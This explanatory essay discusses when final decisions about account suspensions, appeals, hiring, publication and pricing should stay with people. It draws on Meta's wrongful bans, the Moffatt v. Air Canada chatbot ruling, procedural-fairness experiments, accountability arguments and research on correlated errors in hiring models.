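# Keeping final decisions with people: appeals, account suspension, publication, hiring, pricing and partnerships

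## What it means for a person to make the final decision

Companies, employers, online platforms and publishers use AI systems to sort, score and recommend, and some let the systems decide. Many still have people decide whether to close an account, how to answer an appeal, whom to hire or dismiss, what to publish, what to charge and whom to do business with. The final decision is the step that takes effect on a person or business, called the decision subject, unless they appeal. A flag, a score or a recommendation is not a final decision, because something else has to happen before it affects anyone. Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and companies disagree about which final decisions people should make, and they often mean quite different arrangements by "a human decision".

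### One closed account, stage by stage

In March 2026, Meta notified Camille Hanson that it had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband, and the business had nearly a million followers on the two platforms. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report, Meta accused her of breaking its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal, adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision." *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that after the Times asked about her case and four others, Meta admitted it had closed her account by mistake and restored it.

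A closure of this kind begins with detection. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for people who police online services, describes the usual methods. To find material that a platform has removed before, software compares a new file's digital fingerprint with a stored list. For much of the rest, the company trains a classifier on sample posts that reviewers have labelled "abusive" or "not abusive", and the model learns to approximate their labels. People therefore have a part even in detection, because they write the rules and label the examples, but they may never have heard of Camille Hanson.

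A classifier then typically returns a score estimating how likely it is that a post or an account breaks a rule, and someone at the company has chosen the threshold that triggers a response. Meta also counts violations over time. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, a 2026 ruling by the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, explains that a violation can add a strike to an account, that strikes lapse after a year, and that Meta disables accounts that reach a set number. Some violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, can get an account disabled at the first offence, under what the Board calls a "one and done" rule.

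The score is a recommendation if the software passes the case to a reviewer for confirmation, and it becomes the decision if the software acts on it at once. Meta's spokesman said that the company's older automated tools had made all five of the bans the newspaper raised, so Hanson's case probably had no recommendation stage. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY and whose ban was one of the five, received a notice in which Meta attributed both the finding and the action to its technology.

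A suspension notice that names only the rule limits what an appeal can do, because the person can deny the charge but has no particular post to defend. Hanson learned which rule Meta thought she had broken and still asked herself what she had done wrong. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police*, on an earlier wave of bans in 2025, describes a 21-year-old in Texas whom Meta suspended for more than two weeks under its child exploitation policy without telling her which post was at fault. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as giving the subject of a decision enough information to use as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked.

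An appeal is the last chance for a person to review a decision, and may be the first time one does. The Next Web describes Hanson's appeal as automated. The Oversight Board considers an appeal ineffective if the company runs the decision through the same automated process with the same inputs, and it wants users to be able to give their reasons in writing. Human review doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. The BBC spoke to a former teacher from London, whom it calls Ryan, who spent a month appealing against an Instagram ban under its child exploitation policy. The BBC understands that a human moderator double-checked the case and upheld the ban. Weeks later Instagram restored the account and told him he had done nothing wrong.

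Outsiders will find it hard to tell what went wrong with that second look. The moderator may have had only a few seconds, seen only the flagged image, or lacked the power to change the first result. The term "meaningful human involvement" is meant to exclude such cases by requiring someone with the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result.

### Four places for a person

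The trouble with "human in the loop" is that it covers nearly all of these possibilities. Engineers took the phrase from control systems, in which a sensor reports on a machine, a controller adjusts the machine, and the sensor reports again, so a person in the loop can watch the effect of each adjustment. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that decision systems have no such return path. Information comes in from many places, a decision goes out, and nobody routinely expects the result to flow back to where the information came from. When Meta closed the Hansons' business, only a complaint could feed the software's error back into the system.

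A sharper test comes from Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. Take the person away and see whether a decision still comes out. If none does, the person is in the loop, and the contribution is constitutive. If the system produces its decision by default and the person can only prevent, modify or override it, the person is on the loop, and the contribution is corrective. (What counts as the decision is a further question in law. The EU's highest court has held, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.)

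Someone who decides every case is clearly in the loop. People made the decision in the ban that the Oversight Board reviewed. The account had more than 70,000 followers and was just below the number of strikes at which Meta removes accounts automatically. Meta's internal experts looked at two posts that showed a bullseye over a journalist's face, assessed the danger to her, which the strike count did not measure, and disabled the account. But they reviewed the case late, and only because the journalist knew people at Meta and complained to them directly.

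Someone who approves a machine's recommendation is also in the loop, since nothing happens without the approval, but the approver starts from an answer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) sets out a second distinction from Baum and Laux. In a complementary arrangement, the person and the system assess the case independently. In a hybrid one, the way the system presents the case forms part of the person's judgement. An approver who opens a file already marked "fraud" is in a hybrid arrangement. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite having grounds to reject it. The approver formally has as much power as someone who decides from scratch, but may use very little of it.

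A reviewer who sees only appeals is on the loop for the original decision. The closure takes effect before the review, and the reviewer can help only people who learn of it, understand it and manage to object. In the meantime the account usually stays shut. A company can reduce this problem by sending cases to a reviewer without waiting for a complaint. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta told Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. That is much faster than the week Hanson waited for a refusal.

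Someone who supervises a whole system may never review an individual case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this position "over the loop". The person sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, which scales well but "sees individual harm late". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example from radiology. A radiologist who spots a wrong output overrides it and changes that patient's report, while a governance committee looks at the pattern of errors and limits the tool to certain groups of patients. The committee may prevent far more errors than the radiologist catches, but it does nothing for a patient whose scan the tool has already misread.

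An example shows how much these roles differ. Suppose a system marks 10,000 accounts for closure, including 500 false positives, which are accounts that broke no rule.

- A reviewer who examines every case afresh, and clears nine in ten of the innocent accounts, leaves 50 people wrongly banned.
- An approver who sees the same cases with the machine's recommendation attached, and rejects it for three in ten of the innocent accounts, leaves 350.
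- If only appeals reach a person, the number rescued is 500 × the share who appeal × the share of those appeals that the reviewer gets right. With one in five appealing and nine in ten of them succeeding, 90 people get their accounts back and 410 do not.
- A supervisor sees an error rate of 5 per cent and gives none of the 500 an account back. If the supervisor then halves the rate, the next batch of the same size contains 250 fewer mistakes.

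On these numbers, the supervisor soon spares more people than the appeals reviewer does. But the two spare different people, which matters to anyone who has already lost an account. Huang and Grote make a similar distinction. The developers of a model and the organisation using it have to show that it is reliable, which means showing a good overall track record. A person contesting a decision made about them has to find the error in that one result.

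### What the reserved decisions have in common

The decisions that organisations reserve for people tend to seriously affect someone, unlike the verdicts of a spam filter, which few people would want a human to approve one by one. Rodney's sponsors check JuneteenthNY's social media pages to confirm that it is a genuine organisation. After the ban, she said, they found an account with 500 followers and had reason to doubt that the group had existed for 17 years. Reserved decisions also tend to depend on rules that need interpretation. The same footage of an atrocity may be evidence when a human rights group posts it and propaganda when a terrorist organisation does, as TSPA notes, and software that matches one video to another cannot distinguish between these uses.

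The facts are often in dispute too. Hackers had seized Rodney's accounts, and when Meta restored them, it maintained that the ban had been correct because the hackers had broken its child safety rules. Both sides could agree that a violation had occurred, but someone still had to check whether Rodney had committed it. Reversing a mistake also may not undo the harm it caused. The owner of a dress shop in Eindhoven told the BBC that she lost clients while her account was down. An applicant who successfully challenges a rejection may find that somebody else has the job.

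A decision can be serious without requiring much judgment, which is one reason why a single rule for all consequential decisions fits badly. Removing a known image of child abuse is serious, but TSPA observes that effectively no context would make such an image acceptable, so a platform can leave the matching to software. Deciding whether the account holder uploaded the image takes much more judgment.

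A larger difference is in what the decisions do. Refusing an appeal, rejecting an applicant or dismissing a worker passes judgement on a person, who may reasonably want to reply. Setting a price or signing a partnership usually commits the organisation, so the concern is whether someone with authority agreed to the terms and will stand behind them. The organisation itself may be the party that needs protecting. Customers who dislike a price can often go elsewhere and seldom have anywhere to appeal, so a reviewer who saw only appeals would see almost no pricing decisions. Some decisions do both, such as an editor's decision on a manuscript, which judges the author's work and, if the manuscript is accepted, puts the publication's name to it.

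### A reservation in practice

Meta's content enforcement policy is an example of a rule that reserves a final decision for people. In March 2026 the company announced that it would hand much more of this work to AI, and by June, according to Wallace, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still set the policies, train the models, monitor performance and handle high-impact decisions, such as "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement". In a companion announcement, Meta (2026) said less firmly that people will "continue to play a key role" in such decisions. People could play a key role by auditing a sample of appeals once a month, but making the final decision, on an ordinary reading, means that a person decides every appeal.

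Even the stronger wording reserves little for people, because it leaves the closure itself to software. An account holder who never appeals may never have a person consider the case. For those who do appeal, a person is in the loop for the appeal and on the loop for the ban. Meta doesn't specify in that passage whether the reviewer starts afresh or confirms a machine's proposed answer, which in the invented figures above was the difference between 50 wrongful bans and 350. Notebookcheck also remarks that the users in the New York Times report describe something different from Meta's stated rule.

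People hold four main views on rules that reserve final decisions for humans. Some think anyone whose livelihood or reputation is at stake is entitled to be heard by another person, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Others mainly want someone to be accountable for the decision, which requires a person who can give the reasons for it and take the blame if they are bad. A third group would assign each decision to either a human or a machine, depending on which gets more cases right. Sceptics of all such rules argue that human sign-off protects people very little, because reviewers mostly confirm what the machine proposes, and that the protection has to come from somewhere else.

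## The view that people are owed a human judge

Suppose Meta's software wrongly closed one account in a hundred and its human reviewers wrongly closed three. Some people would still think Camille Hanson had a right to have a person judge her case. They believe an organisation can wrong someone by reaching the correct decision in the wrong way. A more common defence of human judgement is that people catch disastrous errors that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, find that defence plausible for now but expect it to "wear thin as technology evolves", so they look for one that would still hold if machines became much better.

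### Dignity, voice, reasons and role reversal

The argument from dignity concerns what it takes to treat someone as a person.

1. People have a right to have others treat them as individuals with a point of view, and not merely as specimens of a type.
2. An organisation that lets software decide from a data profile treats people merely as specimens, because it acts on what others with similar records have done.
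3. So the organisation wrongs them, even if the decision is correct, and a human should decide instead.

On this argument, a shop owner has a complaint if Meta closes her account because it resembles the accounts of fraudsters, even if she turns out to be a fraudster. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, quote the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thinks that law respects people by treating them "as though they had a view or perspective of their own" on how a rule applies to them. Waldron is writing about legal systems, so applying his idea to a company needs further argument. That argument is stronger when the company controls somebody's livelihood.

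The argument from voice concerns people's chance to put their point of view to someone, since a point of view is of little use otherwise.

1. Anyone facing a serious decision has a right to argue their case to someone who can understand the argument and might change the decision because of it.
2. Software can process the words, but it can't understand them or be moved by them.
3. So only a human can give the person a proper hearing.

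The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that adjudication differs from other ways of settling things because the affected party can present proofs and reasoned arguments. He thought that anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys adjudication itself. An appeal form would clearly do this if it sent the user's explanation to a classifier that ignored it.

People also need to know the grounds of a decision before they can argue against it.

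1. Anyone who suffers a serious decision has a right to reasons that they can understand and answer.
2. A complex statistical model can produce an accurate decision without supplying any, and even its engineers may not know which facts made the difference.
3. So the decision should go to someone who can give reasons, meaning a human.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people see even accurate decisions about them as arbitrary when they aren't given reasons they can understand. The reasons are unclear partly because the models are complex and partly because companies keep their systems secret. Putting a human in charge may help with the complexity but not with the secrecy. A Meta employee could have known exactly why Meta was closing Hanson's account and still have told her only which rule she had broken.

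Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's own argument doesn't depend on what a machine can understand or explain. They call the ideal behind it role-reversibility.

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be liable to face judgement in turn.
2. A machine can't go to prison, lose a job or lose a business, so it can never change places with the person it judges.
3. So machines should not judge people, however well they do it.

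Their main example is the criminal jury. Jurors can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of god", which makes the verdict an act of self-rule among equals. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

### Contesting a decision and doing better next time

An organisation can explain a decision without giving people a way to challenge it. Huang and Grote distinguish contestability from recourse, which is advice that helps someone obtain a better decision in future. An employer offers recourse when it tells an applicant rejected by a screening model that one more internship would have got her an interview. To contest the rejection, she needs grounds for demanding that the employer revoke it.

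Offering recourse presupposes that the original decision was correct. It is valuable to people who did fall short, because they can't plan their lives without knowing what institutions require of them. It is much less useful to someone in Hanson's position, who had committed no fraud and so had nothing to change.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) puts the idea in mathematical form. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not, so that the ideal decision is y. The bank can't observe y, so it uses features x, such as income, and chooses a threshold τ for how likely repayment has to be. By its own standards, it should lend if p(x), the true probability of repayment given those features, is greater than τ. In practice it lends if p̂(x̃) is greater than τ, where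 p̂ is its model's estimate of p and x̃ is the data it holds, and either may be wrong.

A decision is "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the one called for by p(x), the probability given the person's true features, and "normatively contestable" if it differs from y, the true outcome. Suppose a bank requires a 0.8 probability of repayment. One applicant's true features give her a probability of 0.85, but the bank has an old salary on file and its model returns 0.7. She can contest the refusal on epistemic grounds, and correcting the salary should settle the matter. Another applicant's features are recorded and assessed correctly and give him 0.75, but he would have repaid. He can contest the refusal on normative grounds because the bank misjudged him, even though it followed its own policy, which accepts turning away some good borrowers.

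Freiesleben and his co-authors identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- The organisation holds false information about the person, and the correct information would change the result.
- It has neglected some further fact that would overturn the result, as when a student accused of cheating can produce the drafts of her essay.
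- Other models with equally good support disagree about this person, so the result depended on an arbitrary choice of model.

Standard explanations of a model's behaviour rarely supply such evidence. An explanation might show, for instance, that an applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. This shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere near her case, and her own refusal may still be right. Huang and Grote also doubt that counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if your income were $5,000 higher", help people find errors in the data. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions.

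An applicant can correct a salary through an online form. Neglected facts are harder, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, so whoever hears the challenge must be able to take in something the system never asked about. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, observe that American proposals for regulating AI focus largely on whole systems and on precautions before anyone uses them. They would add an individual right to contest, modelled on due process, the legal guarantee of a fair procedure. (EU data protection law already includes a right to contest certain automated decisions.)

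### What people regard as fair

Psychologists have studied what makes people feel that a procedure is fair, whether or not it is. Tom Tyler's research on procedural justice, much of it about courts and the police, found that people care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as about what they get. They are more willing to accept a decision that goes against them if the procedure seems fair, and this perceived fairness is part of why they obey the law. A procedure seems fairer when people can speak and when the authority gives reasons for its decision. The chance to speak has this effect even on people whose opinions have little influence on the result, apparently because it acknowledges them as members of the community. But it doesn't work if they feel that no one listened or that the hearing was a sham.

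Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether these findings carry over to machines. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one story in which John Smith loses a dispute over a $2,500 camera, is denied bail, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. At the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7. In March 2021, the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

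| Change to the procedure | Effect on fairness rating, 2020 | Effect on fairness rating, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| An outsider could follow the reasoning | +0.305 | +0.295 |

A hearing raised the algorithm's fairness rating about as much as the human's, so participants saw some point in speaking to a machine. In the larger experiment, a hearing and intelligible reasoning together added 0.582 points, almost exactly what the algorithm lost by not being human. Participants therefore rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither. They rated a human who offered both much fairer than either, but many human decisions, including most rejections of job applicants, come with neither a hearing nor intelligible reasoning.

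The researchers also estimated how much of the gap different beliefs and doubts explained. The belief that the algorithm was less accurate explained 29.3 per cent, and the belief that it was less thorough explained 27.3 per cent. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective explained 12 per cent, and doubts about whether he had a voice explained only 2 per cent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers could not check. If they are roughly right, they weaken the argument from voice. People seem to have favoured the human judge largely because they expected a better decision, even though the stories described both the judge and the algorithm as highly accurate.

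Giving reasons can narrow the gap further. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) had 4,250 people in Germany each read official letters refusing an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a daycare place and a place on a master's course. Some letters gave no reason, some referred only to "applicable regulations", some stated the general rule, and some also applied the rule to the individual. The gap between human and automated decisions was about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale when letters gave individual reasons, compared with more than 0.47 for each of the other kinds of letter.

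Participants could also be easy to satisfy. In the admissions story, a human official who merely cited the regulations scored about as well as one who gave individual reasons, though the citation would have given the applicant nothing to contest. The daycare story is more encouraging. Participants rated a letter telling the mother that her chosen centres were full, which she could check, as fairer than one telling her that she might have got a place if she had considered centres further away. In the other two stories, however, they did not clearly prefer reasons of that kind to advice about what would have changed the result.

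More recent experiments add a human reviewer. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants about decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who considered an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Adding the human fully closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions among White and conservative participants, and partly closed it among Black liberals, even when the human hardly scrutinised the recommendation. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a bad procedure look legitimate. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) also found that people rated decisions attributed to an AI judge as less fair than human ones, and joint decisions as about as fair.

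People do not always want a human to decide. In an online experiment on redistributive decisions, *Ruled by robots* (2024) found that more than 60 per cent of participants chose to have an algorithm decide rather than a human. Participants still rated the humans' decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and their ideas of fairness, so such ratings may not be reliable evidence of what people think of a procedure.

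None of these experiments had people argue their own case to a current language model, which can ask questions and answer objections. The 2020 and 2021 surveys predate ChatGPT, and the machine hearing they described was little more than dictation. The later court experiments asked people to judge decisions as outside observers. Someone who has spent half an hour explaining their case to a capable model after an account suspension might feel better heard than these ratings suggest, or might feel dismissed.

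### Whether a human has to decide

The arguments from voice and reasons require someone who can listen, respond and change the result. They support a human judge only if machines can't do these things, which has become less plausible. In 2022, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cited tests from 2017 in which adding ungrammatical, distracting text cut some reading systems' accuracy from over 75 per cent to 7 per cent. Those systems are long obsolete, and a current model can restate a user's complaint, notice that an invoice is missing and recommend a different outcome once the invoice arrives.

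Defenders can reply that a hearing involves another being recognising that the outcome matters to the person, and that the model still doesn't understand this and only imitates the recognition. Whether they are right depends on whether machines understand anything, and on whether understanding matters when the response would be the same without it. An organisation could also hold long machine hearings that never change anything, a worry Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia raise themselves, but it could equally tell its staff to listen politely and concede nothing. The listener's power to reverse the decision protects the person in both cases, so these two arguments support a right to a real hearing more strongly than a right to a human one.

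The argument from dignity faces a similar difficulty. A clerk who adds up points on a form treats people as specimens, and a model that reads an applicant's whole letter may consider her more closely. The law professor Aziz Huq, who rejects a right to a human decision, points to the damage that human judges' discretion has done. Defenders can insist that only a person can respect another person. In that case the human has to consider the case seriously, because just signing a machine's recommendation shows no respect for the person it affects.

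Role-reversibility requires a human judge, whatever machines become able to do. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that it is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. If judges are made liable to judgement to discourage cruelty, for instance, a machine without spite may not need that deterrent. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that one such end is mercy, which role-reversibility makes easier, and which is both central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate. A company could program its software to forgive one violation in ten, or every first violation, but that would be a lottery or a more lenient rule rather than mercy.

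Mercy matters more in some of the reserved decisions than in others. A manager deciding whether to dismiss a driver after one bad month can be merciful, and probably has a boss who could dismiss the manager too. An employer filling a single vacancy has less room for mercy, since favouring one applicant means rejecting another. The premise about democracy also fits companies less well than juries, because a platform's moderators, unlike jurors, don't judge on behalf of fellow citizens. Abiri similarly argues that good procedures in a platform's court-like appeals can improve how the company uses its power over public speech, but don't show why it should have that power.

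### If people get used to machines

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia expect the fairness gap to shrink, and perhaps reverse, where algorithms can be shown to decide more accurately. If people are uneasy today only because algorithms are unfamiliar, that seems a poor reason to reserve decisions for people permanently. Defenders can reply that the unease matters while it lasts, since people who think a procedure unfair are less likely to cooperate with it. They can also reply that the case for a human judge never depended on fairness ratings, because people can grow used to procedures even if they still wrong them.

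Defenders who use that second reply to discount future contentment can't treat present unease as proof. The finding that a cursory human review satisfies many people is another reason not to rely on such reactions. Ratings like these can help an organisation choose among procedures that are already fair, but they are weak evidence on whether a person has a right to a human decision.

Growing used to machine decisions may not lead people to accept them, either. Abiri points out that social media gave people far more access to an audience than older media did, yet even after years of daily use the public came to question why a few companies should set the rules. Abiri's remedy includes published principles, short plain-language letters explaining serious decisions, and an impartial second review with the power to put things right. An organisation could offer all of this and still let a machine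 make the initial decision.

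## The view that a person must be answerable for the decision

Someone may be content for software to hear their case and still want a person to answer for the result.

### Explanations, questions and consequences

The political scientist Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a board. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Defenders of human decisions argue that a model can produce an explanation for closing an account but can't face consequences if a regulator finds the explanation inadequate.

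Current language models can also answer follow-up questions, sometimes more fully than a nervous manager would. But a forum asks questions to judge the actor, and a judgement against a model has no effect unless a person or a company has to act on it. The argument for making a person answerable therefore depends mostly on the consequences that follow a judgement.

Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. In an influential paper, *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that this no longer works for machines that learn, because neither party can predict their behaviour, even in principle, so neither can fairly be blamed. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

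A human final decision would seem to close the gap, since others can blame whoever approved the decision for doing so. But Matthias is too quick to conclude that no one is responsible for what unpredictable software does. Meta could not have predicted that its software would ban Camille Hanson, but it could predict that the software would ban some innocent people, estimate how many, and decide whether to use it anyway. That seems enough to make a company responsible for the harm, even if no employee deserves blame for her ban in particular.

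### The organisation stays liable

The law can often reach the same result without finding a guilty individual. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, applied for a partial refund and didn't get one.

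In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "remarkable". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

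Rivers didn't need to know how the chatbot worked or which employee had been careless. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) sees the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Its value as a precedent is limited because, as Business Law Today points out, it is not a court decision. The claim also succeeded because Air Canada had been negligent, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might not have been liable. When one company makes the software and another uses it, it can also be unclear which should pay. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American hiring case, a job applicant sued the software vendor.

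People were involved in Moffatt's case from early on, but they didn't solve the problem. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference. Moffatt got the money because a tribunal outside the company could order it to pay.

Defenders of human decisions can reply that $812 does not deter an airline, and that a named manager who had to explain every wrongful refusal to a regulator would have a stronger reason to prevent them. That seems right, but the manager could answer for the whole system without deciding each case. Making a junior reviewer sign every decision could even weaken accountability if the reviewer takes the blame for a machine's error. Accountability is therefore a strong argument for putting a named person in charge of the system, with the power to change it and enough information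 to explain any single result, but a much weaker argument for having a person make every final decision.

### Someone who can make an exception

A second argument is that people who write rules can't foresee every case, so a rule will sometimes produce a result its author would not have wanted. Air Canada's rule against late claims made no allowance for customers the airline had misled. An employee with the authority to waive it could have settled the matter in one email. Athenia Rodney also needed an exception, because hackers had committed the violations on her accounts. Such exceptions are different from mercy, which spares someone the rule was meant to apply to.

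Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that programmers inevitably alter rules when they translate them into code, and that the public, elected officials and courts can't review the changes. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) adds that programmers who coded wrong rules for American benefit programmes did so more often through mistakes or inattention than on purpose. A caseworker who knows the written rule might notice that the computer has applied a different one.

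Citron expects little from such a check, however. A summary of a talk by Citron cites research on automation bias, which limits what a hearing officer can add. Citron's remedy relies more on "a carefully structured inquisitorial model of quality control", in which the authorities look for errors in the system themselves instead of leaving each affected person to fight alone.

Citron was writing about software that followed fixed instructions. A current language model can read the policy and a customer's explanation, and point out that the policy was written without that situation in mind. Since models can now spot exceptions too, the remaining question is who should have the authority to grant them. Giving it to a model is risky because someone who finds a story that works on one copy can try it on all the others. Giving it to staff carries a familiar risk, since a manager can use it to favour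 a friend as well as to help an unusual applicant.

An organisation might compromise by having the model refer odd cases to a person. That would help only people whose cases the model classed as odd. Anyone else would need a way to reach a person directly, which is a good reason to have human appeals even where software makes the first decision.

### The same mistake everywhere

One advantage of human decision-makers is that their quirks differ. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) imagine a hiring manager who interviews only candidates wearing purple shoelaces. They argue that a single arbitrary rejection like this doesn't wrong the candidate, because private employers generally have no duty to choose sensibly. The candidate can try the next employer. But if one system replaces a thousand managers, its quirks can shut the same person out of a whole field, which Creel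 and Hellman think does require justification.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good candidate 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use one model and so make the same errors, the probability is 10 per cent.

Most real markets will fall somewhere in between. The employers might share a few models, in which case the probability is 0.1ᵏ for *k* independent models. Or they might use ten different models whose errors are correlated, perhaps because the developers trained them on similar data. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that in a fraction ρ of cases all ten models give one common verdict, and that in the rest they err independently. Each model still makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, the correlation between the errors of any two models is ρ, and the probability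 that all ten are wrong is

ρ × 0.1 + (1 − ρ) × 0.1¹⁰,

which is very close to ρ/10 unless ρ is tiny.

| How the ten employers decide | Chance that all ten wrongly reject her |
|---|---|
| Ten independent judgements | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five independent models, each used by two employers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two independent models, each used by five employers | 1 in 100 |
| Ten models with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors | about 1 in 33 |
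| One shared model | 1 in 10 |

The fourth row depends on the pattern of correlation as well as its size. If candidates instead vary smoothly in how easily models misjudge them (following a beta distribution, a common choice), a correlation of 0.3 gives about 1 in 500, which is still about twenty million times the figure for independent errors. Ten vendors can therefore give a candidate much less protection than ten independent chances would.

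Language models seem to make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had instead picked applicants independently at random, about 0.3 per cent would have got none.

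Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten newer open models by having each one repeatedly choose between two invented job candidates. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If each model's preference were decided by a coin toss, about 1 per cent of candidates would be excluded. The models excluded 5.6 per cent before post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, and 17.3 per cent after it.

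Most of that increase had causes other than demographic bias, probably because the models had become better at matching qualifications to the job. If so, many of the additional exclusions may have been sensible. The difference by age is harder to excuse, since the trained models excluded 20.1 per cent of older candidates and 14.5 per cent of younger ones, although both groups had the same qualifications and differed only in names and graduation dates.

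*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines the results of about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4 per cent, or about 20 people, got a negative recommendation every time. If the decisions had been independent, at the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, this would have happened to roughly 1 in 6,000. The group is small, but rejections also clustered more than chance would predict among people who had made fewer applications.

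The researchers contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if each company decided independently. The comparison is limited because the experiment's designers made their invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and careful human managers would also tend to agree about the weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they can't say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

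### Does a shared model leave more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that the exclusion argument doesn't account for the number of jobs. If ten employers with one vacancy each use the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and so on. A candidate rejected by one employer can still be hired by another, because the best candidates leave the pool as they find jobs. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share a model. In Kim and colleagues' simulated market, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the favoured candidates had more offers to choose from.

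Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the worry that a shared model wastes information. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models two firms that take turns to hire one candidate each, using either their own method or a more accurate public algorithm. Under some plausible assumptions, each firm does better by choosing the public algorithm, yet together they would hire better people if both used their own methods, because independent methods sometimes catch what the public one misses. The loss need not be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on it in a related model and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave.

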